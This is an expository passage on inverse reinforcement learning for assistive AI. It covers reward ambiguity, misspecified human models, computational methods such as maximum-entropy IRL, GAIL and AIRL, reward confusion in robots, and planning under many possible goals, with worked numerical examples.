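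In the wall example, shaping was harmless because the potential depended on the blocks that were actually there. Here the reward has become attached to the press itself, whether or not coffee follows. While the machine worked, every press produced coffee, so observation could not show what a press without coffee is worth.

Skalse and colleagues prove general results about this ambiguity. For most kinds of data, including demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person, it does no harm if the learned reward is used only to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. But it matters when the effects of actions change. If an action has different consequences in a new environment, then for any value, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. This result assumes that rewards can depend on the next state. Under that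 assumption, it is a problem for an assistant that learns first and helps later, because helping changes what the person's actions lead to.

Some assumptions about the reward remove this ambiguity. If the person cares only about which state they are in, the kitchen example has a single answer. The gap between pressing and waiting, 0.9, must equal γ times the difference between having coffee and not having it, so that difference is 1. Cao and colleagues give the conditions under which rewards of this kind are determined up to a constant. But the assumption is false for anyone who cooks for pleasure, because they value the cooking itself.

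### Watching in more than one setting

Further settings can do the same work without assuming anything new about what people value. Cao and colleagues prove that watching noisy agents with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, usually determines the reward up to a constant. The coffee drinker shows how:

| Situation | Presses if they want coffee | Presses if they want to press |
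|---|---|---|
| Working machine, γ = 0.9 | 71% | 71% |
| Working machine, γ = 0.5 | 62% | 99% |
| Broken machine, γ = 0.9 | 50% | over 99.9% |

The settings have to differ in the right way. Watching the same person at ten working machines reveals no more than watching them at one. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of shaping, with the reward remaining ambiguous if a non-trivial shaping in one environment can match a non-trivial shaping in the other. Comparing an impatient person with a patient one also requires them to want the same thing, and an assistant that sees two people press at different rates can't easily tell whether they differ in patience or in what they want.

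The method also depends on people making mistakes. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that someone who always takes the best action reveals which action is best, but not how much better it is than the others. Someone whose choices are noisy reveals both, provided the observer has the right model of the noise.

An assistant that acts while it learns has an advantage here over one that only watches recordings. Each time it opens a door or moves an object, it slightly changes the environment and sees how the person responds. It could also ask questions, such as which of two short stretches of behaviour the person prefers. According to Skalse and colleagues, unlimited noisy comparisons of this kind would determine the reward of every possible transition. But if all the examples came from a kitchen where the machine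 worked, the reward for pressing the button on a broken machine would still be undetermined.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) note in *Reward Compatibility* that this extra information is not always available. They propose grading candidate rewards instead of searching for the true one. A candidate scores well if the observed behaviour earns close to the highest return possible under it. This allows for imperfect demonstrators, but the all-zero reward still gets the highest possible score.

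### A planner that nobody can observe

Everything so far assumes that the assistant knows how the person turns a goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner, which takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The assistant sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

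Without any limits on the planner p, every reward function R fits the observed behaviour, because p could ignore R and always return the observed policy. Being cautious doesn't protect the assistant either. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function makes its regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, at least half as large as the worst regret any policy could have. If a block is worth +1 on one side and −1 on the other, and the assistant doesn't know which side is which, choosing by coin toss already limits its expected regret to half the worst case.

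People commonly escape such results by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that simplicity doesn't help. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits must contain the information in the policy, since applying the planner to the reward yields the policy. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly longer:

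- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes whichever action pays most at once, with a reward of 1 for doing what the person does and 0 otherwise;
- a planner that takes whichever action pays least at once, with the negative of that reward.

The first two would leave an assistant with nothing to do, because under the first the person wants nothing and under the second they already get everything they want at every step.

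The argument also covers a more disturbing alternative, which reverses both halves of the pair that people would consider correct. In the reversed pair, the person wants the opposite of R and always chooses the actions that serve that goal worst. The two reversals cancel, so both pairs predict the same behaviour in every environment, and watching the person in more settings can't tell them apart. The reversed pair also takes about as long a program to describe as the original. An assistant that believed the reversed pair would knock down the wall, because it would conclude that the person hates walls and keeps building them by mistake.

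In the joystick example, someone who wants the cup and has β = 1 pushes left 73% of the time. So does someone who wants the canteen and has β = −1, which means they favour the worse action. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds on the two objects and a 5% chance that the person is perverse in this way. As the pushes to the left mount up, its belief in the cup rises towards 0.95 but never goes higher. The remaining 5% is its original doubt about the person's competence, which no amount of steering will reduce. The assistant in the earlier example would still help, because it needed a belief of only 0.75. If a wrong nudge lost 20 times what a right one gained, it would never be confident enough to help.

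### How much the argument proves

Program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could devise a language in which the correct pair takes a single symbol, so they restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation are short. Researchers have not settled on a definition of a reasonable language.

Even a small difference in length between the two pairs could matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit. If the reversed pair took ten more bits to describe than the correct one, the prior would favour the correct pair by about 1,000 to 1, which would be enough for most purposes. However, nothing guarantees that the reversed pair is the longer one. A penalty for walls takes no more bits to write down than a reward for them, and picking the smallest number is no harder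 than picking the largest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is much longer than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their evidence is that human biases are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a correct planner would have to encode why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as rational also differ between cultures and people, and even within one person, so choosing a correct pair requires information that the policy doesn't contain. The conjecture is plausible, but nobody has measured the difference in length.

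Other measures of simplicity work no better. The absurd pairs of planner and reward still count as simple when the measure includes the program's running time. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone, favours these pairs, because each has either a trivial reward or a trivial planner.

The argument applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls in a poker game against Bob with a strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident play that he holds the better cards. The call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. Someone who could see whether her reasoning used the cards or Bob's manner could tell the goals apart, but would first have to know what each part of her thinking represented.

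People make such judgements about each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how sensibly they act. Even a very weak assumption, that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, is enough to rule out the person who hates walls.

A person might take a snack now even though a good meal will be ready in two hours. They may prefer the snack, or they may prefer the meal and have given in to impatience. The first explanation attributes the choice to the person's reward and the second to their planner. Both predict the choice equally well, even if it is repeated every evening. The difference still matters to an assistant, which would fetch the snack under the first explanation and hide it under the second.

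### Small errors in the human model

Designers usually resolve this by assuming a planner, such as the Boltzmann rule, but the assumption is never quite right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine how wrong the inferred reward can be when the assumed model is slightly wrong and data are unlimited. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of all policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking).

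| Error in the human model | Smallest error that IRL can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Wrong β | 0 |
| Wrong discount factor, by any amount | no better than 0.5 |
| Wrong beliefs about what actions do, by any amount | no better than 0.5 |
| Small errors in the observed action frequencies | no better than 1 |

A wrong β only rescales the reward. The assistant that overestimated β in the joystick example did worse because it became confident too early. More data fixes that problem, but it does not fix the other errors.

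In the snack example, assuming the wrong discount factor can lead an assistant to infer the wrong preference. Suppose the snack is worth 8.5 and the meal 10, and the person's discount factor is 0.9 per hour. When the meal is two hours away, it is worth 8.1 to them, so they take the snack. An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 calculates that a meal worth 10 would be worth 9.03 after discounting. That is more than the snack, so the assistant concludes that the meal can't be worth 10. If its only other hypothesis is that the meal is worth 7, it accepts that one. Later, when it could serve either at once, it brings the snack, although the person would prefer the meal.

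These guarantees concern the worst case, which is unusual when the error is very small. Potentials cancel only at the right discount factor. If the assumed factor is off by 0.01, a hundredth of each potential is left over, so a potential of 100 creates a false reward of 1. A tiny error therefore does serious damage only if the person's true reward contains large amounts that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the set of possible rewards might exclude such cases, as long as the set still contains the true reward.

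The result for action frequencies has a similar explanation. Someone who barely cares which object they get might push left 50.1% of the time if they prefer the cup and 49.9% if they prefer the canteen. A tiny error in these frequencies is enough to reverse the inferred preference and give the worst score of 1, because the scale doesn't account for how strongly people care. The mistake would hardly matter to the person, unless they do care and are very clumsy with the joystick.

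The discount factor is a more practical worry, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. An error of 0.05, as in the snack example, would not be surprising.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan had studied the same question in 2022. Skalse and Abate object that the 2022 analysis measures error by the numerical distance between rewards, which can be tiny for two rewards that rank everything in opposite ways, such as 0.01 and −0.01 for the same block. They add that it assumes a single best-fitting reward, which the ambiguities above usually rule out, and that many of its results rely on strong log-concavity, a technical condition that may not hold in typical problems.

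### Learning the biases along with the goal

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two ways to make the human model less wrong: adding known biases by hand, or learning the model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to the second, so it needs its own assumptions. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) cites Shah and colleagues (2019) as investigating which assumptions are enough.

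Armstrong and Mindermann mention two assumptions that researchers have tried. One is that the person's planner is close to noisily rational, so learning can start from that model and adjust it. The other is that the assistant has some examples where it already knows the goal. In the joystick case, someone could ask the person to fetch the cup. If the person mostly pushes left, β is positive, and the 5% doubt about their competence shrinks with each further push left. This works only if the person adopts the goal they were given.

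De Peuter and Kaski built an assistant that infers goals and biases together while it gives advice. It keeps a belief over combinations of the two. At each step it suggests an action, and the person, who stays in charge, either takes the suggestion or does something else. In their model, the person first chooses an action by a Boltzmann rule and then switches to the suggested one with probability

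exp(β₂ × gain) ÷ (1 + exp(β₂ × gain))

where the gain is how much better the suggestion looks to the person, and β₂ is how reliably they make this comparison. If the suggestion looks better by 1 and β₂ = 1, they accept it 73% of the time. If a bias hides the improvement, they accept it only half the time. A refusal can therefore mean that the advice didn't serve the goal or that the person misjudged it, and the assistant weighs both explanations. It can also choose advice to which people with different biases would react differently.

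In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a stock of products, the assistant that inferred biases did better than one that ignored them. The assistant already knew the form of the simulated people's biases and only had to infer the settings. Real people could have biases of other forms, which the assistant would have to explain as part of the goal.

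## Whether inference works with high-dimensional observations

Even with unlimited data, several goals can fit the same behaviour. A real assistant also has limited computing time and a limited number of demonstrations. These limits matter more when observations have more dimensions, because the algorithm takes longer to work out what behaviour a candidate reward predicts, may need more demonstrations, and finds more features of the scene that fit the person's behaviour by coincidence. Researchers have greatly reduced the computing time. The number of demonstrations needed depends on what the assistant tries to learn, and misleading features remain a serious problem.

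### A planning problem inside every update

To evaluate a candidate reward, an IRL algorithm has to compute how a person with that reward would behave, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves one of these problems in every round, and Ziebart and colleagues' method solves one each time it adjusts the weights.

The main computation in maximum-entropy IRL is Z(θ), a sum over every possible trajectory. With 5 actions and 20 steps, there are 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, trajectories. Dynamic programming avoids listing them by working backwards from the last step and storing one total per state, which is reused for every trajectory that passes through that state. With 25 states, this takes about 25 × 5 × 20 = 2,500 additions. The robot arm with a trillion states would need about 10¹⁴ additions for every update, slightly more than the number of trajectories.

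Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, timed the maximum-entropy method on square grids with coloured objects scattered over them. A single update took 0.017 seconds with 25 states and 20,942 seconds, nearly six hours, with 9,025. The number of states grew 361-fold and the time more than a million-fold, even though a position on the larger grid can be described by just two numbers, a row and a column.

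Li and Burdick's own method took 3.3 seconds on the larger grid. For each state it learns a number f(s), which is the reward there plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards. The reward and the probability of each move can then be calculated from f. Suppose a person in a cell with f = 5 can move left, to a cell with f = 4, or right, to a cell with f = 6. The best move is worth 6, so with γ = 0.9 the reward of the current cell is 5 − 0.9 × 6 = −0.4. With β = 1, the probability of moving right is 88%. The algorithm adjusts f until these probabilities fit the person's moves, without solving a planning problem.

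The timed programs were written with different software, so the exact ratio means little, but a gap this large is hard to explain by software alone. The method does require the transition rule, at least for the states the person visited.

Li and Burdick also applied it to patients with spinal cord injuries, who shifted their weight on a sensor to follow a physician's instructions. A grid of 100 × 100 positions and eight directions of movement gave 80,000 states. They estimated that 100 updates would take about a minute, compared with two to four weeks for the other methods. This experiment shows that the calculation is feasible, but it couldn't test whether the inferred rewards were right because nobody knew the patients' true rewards.

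### Estimating Z from samples

Robots raise a further difficulty, because the transition rule is often unknown. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate Z from trajectories that the robot actually tries:

Z ≈ average of exp(R(ξ)) ÷ q(ξ) over the sampled trajectories

R(ξ) is the total reward of trajectory ξ under the current guess. (The paper uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) q(ξ) is the probability that the sampling method produces ξ, and dividing by it corrects for trajectories that come up too often.

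The choice of q strongly affects the estimate of Z. Suppose a task has a million possible trajectories. Ten succeed, each with exp(R) = 1, and the rest fail, each with exp(R) of about two billionths. Z is almost exactly 10. Someone who draws 1,000 trajectories at random has a 99% chance of missing all ten successes, in which case they would estimate Z at 0.002. If they draw one success, the estimate jumps to 1,000. Drawing only from the ten successes, with equal probability, gives 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 every time.

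The ideal sampler therefore produces trajectories in proportion to exp(R), which means it behaves like the person in the model. No such sampler exists at the start, because the reward is still unknown, so guided cost learning improves both together:

1. The robot tries the task with its current policy and adds the results to a pool.
2. The algorithm adjusts the reward so that the demonstrations become more probable relative to the pool.
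3. It improves the policy a little under the new reward, and the cycle repeats.

Older methods solved a full planning problem each time the reward changed, while this method takes a single policy improvement step. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) points out that the ideal sampler for the true reward reproduces the demonstrations, so the procedure yields both a reward and a policy that imitates the person.

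Finn and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to teach a real robot tasks such as placing a dish gently in a rack. The reward was a neural network that took the robot's state as input, without features designed by hand. They note that when a task is too complex for a few demonstrations to produce a good reward everywhere, the learned policy can still work, and one can keep just the policy. This is a sensible fallback for a robot that will stack the dishes by itself, but an assistant needs the reward, which may be poor in these cases.

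Estimating Z still takes a lot of computation, even with sampling. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls Z the main computational challenge of maximum-entropy IRL and says that earlier deep methods needed many long demonstrations and repeated rounds of sampling.

### Dropping the reward, and trying to get it back

A learner that only has to imitate may not need a reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove that when the reward function is unrestricted, running maximum-entropy IRL and then reinforcement learning produces a learner that visits each state, and takes each action there, as often as the expert does (with later steps discounted). The learner could therefore aim to match those frequencies directly.

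Matching the recorded behaviour exactly is a bad target when demonstrations are few, because most states in a large environment never appear in the recordings and the learner would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, uses a looser comparison. Its learner earns reward when a second network, the discriminator, wrongly classifies its behaviour as the expert's.

When this works perfectly, the discriminator can no longer distinguish between the two. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, its output is then 0.5 in every case. The learner's reward is the negative logarithm of that output, so it becomes 0.69 for everything. Like the all-zero reward, a constant reward gives no reason to prefer one outcome over another.

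Even before that point, the discriminator measures how much an action resembles what the person did, not how much it would help them. In the kitchen with the broken coffee machine, the recordings only show the person pressing the button. Fetching coffee from another floor looks nothing like that, so it would score badly. An assistant has to compare outcomes the person never produced, often reached by means the person never used, so it needs a reward that still applies when the means change.

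*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines this requirement. A learned reward is disentangled from a set of transition rules if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every rule in the set. The paper's method, AIRL, still trains the learner and discriminator against each other, but splits what the discriminator learns into a reward that depends only on the current state and a shaping term. The shaping term absorbs the potentials that made the coffee drinker look like a button-presser.

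*f-IRL* (2020) gives a theorem that any reward disentangled under all possible transition rules must depend on the state alone. AIRL's guarantee also assumes that the true reward has this form, so it excludes people who enjoy the cooking itself. The guarantee places a condition on the transition rule as well. According to *oIRL* (2020), which extends AIRL to tasks with several stages, learned rewards are generally "heavily entangled" with the environment in which they were learned.

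*IQ-Learn* (2021) removes the contest as well as the planning problem. Like Li and Burdick's method, it learns values first and computes the reward afterwards. It trains one function, a soft Q, which is the action value for someone who also gets a bonus for varying their actions. The policy follows directly from Q, and the reward is what remains after subtracting the value of what comes next:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

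Behaviour alone doesn't determine that subtracted value, so the method still can't distinguish wanting coffee from wanting to press the button. Faster algorithms make it practical to fit a reward to high-dimensional data, but they don't resolve the ambiguity in that data.

### One unseen state can change the answer

Lazzati and colleagues asked how much data a learner needs to find the whole feasible set of rewards, rather than a single reward, when there are many states.

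They study a setting that favors the learner. The environment is a linear MDP, in which the transition rule and the reward are both weighted sums of d known features. The expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the learner can pick any state and ask what the expert does there. Even with these advantages, they prove that any method with a reliable guarantee needs a number of expert samples that grows in proportion to the number of states.

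This can happen with the driver who chooses between highways and back roads. Suppose an assistant has checked a million junctions, and the driver took the highway at every one. Any weight on highways of zero or more fits these choices. If the driver takes the back road at the one junction the assistant has not checked, only a weight of zero fits, as before. Because one state can shrink the feasible set from infinitely many rewards to one, the assistant can't be sure of the set until it has checked nearly every state. That would take over 30,000 years for the robot arm's trillion states, at one question per second.

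Lazzati and colleagues also prove that the difficulty disappears if the learner already knows the expert's policy. The learner then only has to learn how the environment works, and the amount of exploration this requires depends on the number of features and the length of the task. But no assistant starts out knowing what a person would do in every situation.

The theorem is about estimating the feasible set, so it doesn't rule out every kind of IRL. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations depended on the number of features alone, because they aimed only to match the expert's performance.

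### Grading rewards instead of listing them

Grading candidate rewards by their compatibility with the behaviour, the alternative that Lazzati and colleagues propose, needs far less data. The grade of a candidate r is its shortfall:

shortfall(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r)

J* is the highest return any policy could earn under r, and J_E is the return of the expert's policy. The feasible set contains exactly the rewards for which the shortfall, J* − J_E, is zero. A reward is compatible if its shortfall is no greater than a threshold the user chooses.

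The learner no longer needs to know what the expert does in every state, only how much return the expert earns. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expert's average feature totals are enough to work that out for every candidate. A rare junction where the driver takes the back road hardly changes those totals. The learner explores the environment to estimate J*, subtracts the estimate of J_E and accepts or rejects the candidate. Up to constants and minor factors, the demonstrations and exploratory runs that suffice in a linear MDP are:

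demonstrations: H³d ÷ ε² × log(1/δ)

exploratory runs: H⁵d ÷ ε² × (d + log(1/δ))

H is the number of steps in a run, ε is the largest allowed error in the estimated shortfall, and δ is the probability of exceeding that error. Neither formula contains the number of states, so a problem with a trillion states needs no more data than one with a thousand.

The amount of data required can still be large. The formulas give about 120,000 demonstrations and 52 million exploratory runs for a problem with ten steps, ten features and rewards between −1 and 1 at each step, given an error of 0.5 and 95% confidence. These are worst-case bounds, and a practical system might need far less, as Abbeel and Ng's did. Lazzati and colleagues ran no experiments that would show how much less, and they acknowledge that few real environments are linear in this sense.

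Compatibility also gives up any claim to find the true reward. Their example is a woman who can choose between a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup. She likes the muffin slightly more than the cake and hates the soup, so she always eats the muffin:

| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her true reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake slightly better | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
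| Soup slightly better, cake hated | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Only soup is good | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The second candidate is nearly right, so compatibility improves on the feasible set, which would reject it. But the third candidate gets the same score. If the muffins ran out, an assistant that used the third candidate would serve her soup, which she hates. Her choices only showed how good the muffin is compared with the best alternative, so a score based on them can't rank the alternatives.

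The 2025 follow-up extends the method to people who don't act optimally, provided that the learner is given a range for how far they fall short. If the person is known to lose at least some reward through mistakes, the learner can also rule out the all-zero reward, because nobody can fall short under it. An assistant would need some independent measure of the person's skill to set that range.

In the same paper, Lazzati and colleagues cover learners that have only recordings and can't explore, which matters when exploring could damage a helicopter or injure someone. For these learners, their guarantees cover only environments with a finite number of states, and the amount of data needed again grows with that number. They leave learning from fixed recordings in large state spaces to later work.

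### Rewards that fit for the wrong reason

The bounds above assume that somebody has already chosen the right features. Finn and colleagues describe how much work that took in earlier systems, such as one for table tennis whose features included the distance between the ball and the opponent's elbow. Ho and Ermon add that if the true reward can't be built from the chosen features, matching the expert on those features may not reproduce the expert's behaviour. Neural networks avoid both problems because they can take raw observations and represent almost any reward, but this includes many wrong rewards that fit the data.

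Some of these fit by chance. Suppose a person has made 20 choices between two options, and each pixel in a million-pixel image is brighter at random in one option or the other. A given pixel has about a one-in-a-million chance of being brighter in all 20 chosen options. Across the image, the chance that at least one pixel fits every choice is roughly 60%, though real pixels vary together, which lowers the figure. After 40 choices the chance is about one in a million, so more data soon removes these chance fits.

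Other coincidences come from how people and robots normally behave, and more of the same data doesn't remove them. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated robots. One reached for a target, one fed a patient with a spoon and one scratched an itch on a patient's arm. The learner saw pairs of trajectories, with the better one in each pair labelled, and fitted a reward using the Boltzmann rule with two options. These are comparisons rather than demonstrations, but the learner has the same task of finding a reward that explains the choices.

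The true reward generated the labels, so the researchers could check the answers. They gave the learner 52,326 comparisons and all the information it needed. They then trained a robot on the learned reward and another on the true one:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
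| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards ranked almost all new pairs correctly but still produced bad behaviour. Poor training of the robots can't explain this, because on every task the learned reward gave the bad behaviour a higher score than it gave the robot trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, the learned reward averaged 277 for the bad policy and 124 for the policy trained on the true reward.

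In nearly all the feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it closer to the mouth almost always meant moving it further back. The network learned to reward moving back, and the robot carried the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind their head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement correlated slightly with high reward, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

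*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion. Recordings of spoons behind people's heads would have corrected it, unlike the ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data. But which recordings are missing isn't known in advance. Missing data may well be a bigger problem with demonstrations than with these comparisons, since people rarely demonstrate what they don't want.

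One remedy is to remove the features that don't matter. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds from the reaching robot's input, its performance improved drastically, and it fell almost in proportion to the number of these features they left in. Removing features did not help with feeding, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the learner needed.

Removing too much information from the observations can also make inference fail. In a separate test of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time with a reward learned from full information. When the researchers hid the food from the reward network, success fell to 4%, because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same restricted view, so the task could be done without seeing the food. The failure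 came from the learner being unable to work out what the task was.

Accuracy on held-out data did little to predict these problems. Some networks that ranked 99.5% of validation pairs correctly produced worse behaviour than networks that had learned from less data and ranked 98.5% correctly. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for straying from the recorded situations, but its behaviour got even worse. They suggest collecting new comparisons as the robot's behaviour changes. An assistant that works alongside someone is well placed to do this, provided its first mistakes are harmless enough for the person to correct.

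### Recognising what a racing driver wants

An assistant can avoid much of this difficulty if it doesn't have to learn the reward from the person. In *Dreaming to Assist*, DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (2024) built an assistant for simulated car racing that only has to recognise which of two known goals the driver has. In one version, the driver wants either to overtake an opponent or to stay behind it. In the other, the driver prefers either the left or the right side of the opponent. The driver keeps control throughout, and the assistant adds its own steering and acceleration to the driver's.

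Their system, Dream2Assist, contains a world model, a network that keeps a compact running summary of what has happened and uses it to predict what comes next. One output uses the same summary to predict the reward, and another uses it to predict the driver's intention. DeCastro's group trained the intention output on drivers whose goals they knew. The assistant learns which corrections to make from a reward for finishing, penalties for collisions and for leaving the track, and a small penalty for every intervention. It also receives the reward that an expert with the inferred goal would predict for the current situation.

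The drivers were artificial. The researchers trained a separate set of drivers for each goal and saved copies partway through training to stand in for people who make mistakes. On a difficult stretch of track with sharp bends, this is how far each assistant changed the average distance that five imperfect drivers covered:

| Assistant | Drivers trying to overtake | Drivers staying behind |
|---|---|---|
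| Dream2Assist | +71.8 m | +60.5 m |
| World model without intentions | −11.3 m | −21.1 m |
| Adversarial imitation | −28.9 m | −216.6 m |

The imitation method, a relative of GAIL, did worst of the three. In tests on a straight stretch, it tended to make every driver stay behind, or it got stuck between left and right and stopped moving. This is only one system, built for a different purpose, but it shows what can happen when an assistant copies a mixture of people who want incompatible things.

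Dream2Assist's gains also varied widely, with standard deviations of 44 and 50 metres. Drivers trying to overtake got further along the track but scored slightly lower on their own objective, an average drop of 1.2 points, though with a spread of 3.3. When drivers of this type were already nearly perfect, the assistant reduced their progress and speed and caused more collisions.

The test was also easier than "high-dimensional" might suggest, because the assistant received measurements such as speed, heading and tyre slip, along with points marking the edge of the track, but no camera images. Its training required labelled intentions and an expert's reward predictions for each one. Real drivers may not fit these labelled intentions. In a separate study by DeCastro and colleagues, 48 people drove the same stretches in a simulator, and only six showed a statistically significant preference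 for one side when overtaking.

An assistant can recognise a driver's goal and still help badly. For comparison, DeCastro and colleagues built a simpler assistant that had no world model and saw only the last second and a half of driving. It identified the driver's intention as accurately as Dream2Assist had in training, with an F1 score of 98%, but it gave much worse help and regularly steered the car off the track. The researchers suggest that it had not learned well which situations would earn reward. Overtaking and staying behind reward opposite things, and the simpler assistant had not been trained to predict the reward for either.

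## Whether inference works with very many possible goals

Dream2Assist had to tell two goals apart, and most of the assistants in the experiments so far had fewer than ten to choose from. In the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built, the person could want any of about 10^400 houses. If all were equally likely, identifying the right one would take log₂ 10^400, or about 1,329 bits of information.

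A person can supply those bits only through actions. One action out of 20,000 gives at most 14.3 bits, so the person would need at least 94 actions to single out a house. A simulated builder in the game places and breaks blocks 245 times to finish about 90% of a house. Even if each of these actions gave the maximum information, more than a third of the work would be done before the assistant knew the plan. If the person has only two sensible moves at each step, a move reveals at most one bit, and the assistant would need at least 1,329 of the session's 1,500 steps.

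Laidlaw and colleagues state the figure 10^400 without deriving it. If each of a house's 576 cells could hold any of ten block types, there would be 10^576 possible grids, and about five block types would give 10^400.

### Houses are not random grids

The count is based on the assumption that all the houses are equally likely. If they were, an assistant could hardly help at all. Each of the 576 cells would be equally likely to hold any of five materials, whatever the other cells held, so seeing a stone block in one cell would not help the assistant predict the next, even when only one cell was left to fill.

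Real houses have walls and roofs, so a block is a good clue to its neighbours. As a crude model, imagine the 576 cells in a line, where each cell has a 90% chance of matching the one before it and the other four materials share the remaining 10%. The person fills the cells in order, and the assistant guesses each one beforehand:

| | All grids equally likely | Neighbours usually match |
|---|---|---|
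| Bits needed to identify the house | 1,337 | 387 |
| Number of equally likely houses with the same uncertainty | 4 × 10^402 | 3 × 10^116 |
| Chance of guessing the next cell | 20% | 90% |
| Expected wrong guesses in the whole house | 461 | 58 |

In the right-hand column, the assistant still faces the equivalent of 10^116 possibilities after the first block, so it is far from knowing the house. The structure of its prior nevertheless helps it guess the second block correctly nine times out of ten.

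Fern and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for assistants whose unwanted help does no harm. Their examples are a doorman who opens doors ahead of someone and a program that offers shortcuts to folders on a computer. If the doorman opens the wrong door, the person walks through another one and loses nothing. The assistant discards every goal that the person's actions have ruled out, weights the rest by their prior probability, and offers the action that would suit the largest weighted share of them.

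Each time the person turns down an offer, the total prior probability of the remaining goals falls by at least half. If the offered action suited more than half of that probability, the refusal eliminates all of those goals. If it suited less than half, then so did the action the person chose instead, because the assistant would otherwise have offered that one. The probability of the remaining goals can never fall below the prior probability of the true goal, so

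number of wrong offers ≤ −log₂(prior probability of the person's goal)

An assistant that gives the true goal a prior probability of one in a million will make at most 19 wrong offers. The average number of wrong offers over all goals is at most the entropy of the prior. This bound is loose for the line of cells, where it allows 387 wrong offers but the assistant would make about 58.

A wrong prior increases the bound by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assistant's prior is from the true distribution of goals. In the line of cells, an assistant that wrongly treats all grids as equally likely has a bound of 1,337, and it would guess wrong about 461 times. If the prior gives the person's goal no probability at all, the bound is infinite.

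These guarantees don't carry over directly to Minecraft, because someone has to break any block placed by mistake. The assistant therefore also has to decide when a guess is good enough to act on, which requires planning.

### The cost of planning under uncertainty

The assistant's planning problem is a POMDP whose hidden state is the goal. In general, solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method avoids exponential running times in the worst case.

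Fern and Tadepalli (2010) showed that assistance is not an easier case, even though only the goal is hidden and it never changes. This holds even when every action has only one possible outcome, because the person may still choose at random, which can make the problem as unpredictable as a random environment would. However, the proof uses cases in which the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until the end. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" and expect real people to reveal more.

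Planning becomes harder still if the person is a second player who may be teaching. The coordinator in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reduction has to choose a rule that tells the person what to do under every possible goal. With |A_H| actions for the person, |A_R| for the robot and |Θ| goals, the number of combinations to consider at each step is

|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

Malik and colleagues found that the planner needn't list these rules. It works backwards from the end of the task, so at each step it has already computed how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions. Because the person knows the goal, the planner can work out the person's best action under each goal separately and discard all the other rules. This leaves only the robot's |A_R| actions to choose from, and the result is still optimal.

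They timed this on a cooking task with two ingredients, where each player could add either ingredient or nothing:

| Possible recipes | Combinations with rules listed | Time with rules listed | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 s |

The method also works for people who make mistakes, as long as their choices depend on the values of their actions, as in the Boltzmann model. In a version with three ingredients, the best pair of policies always produced the right dish, while a robot using standard IRL made the wrong dish up to half the time.

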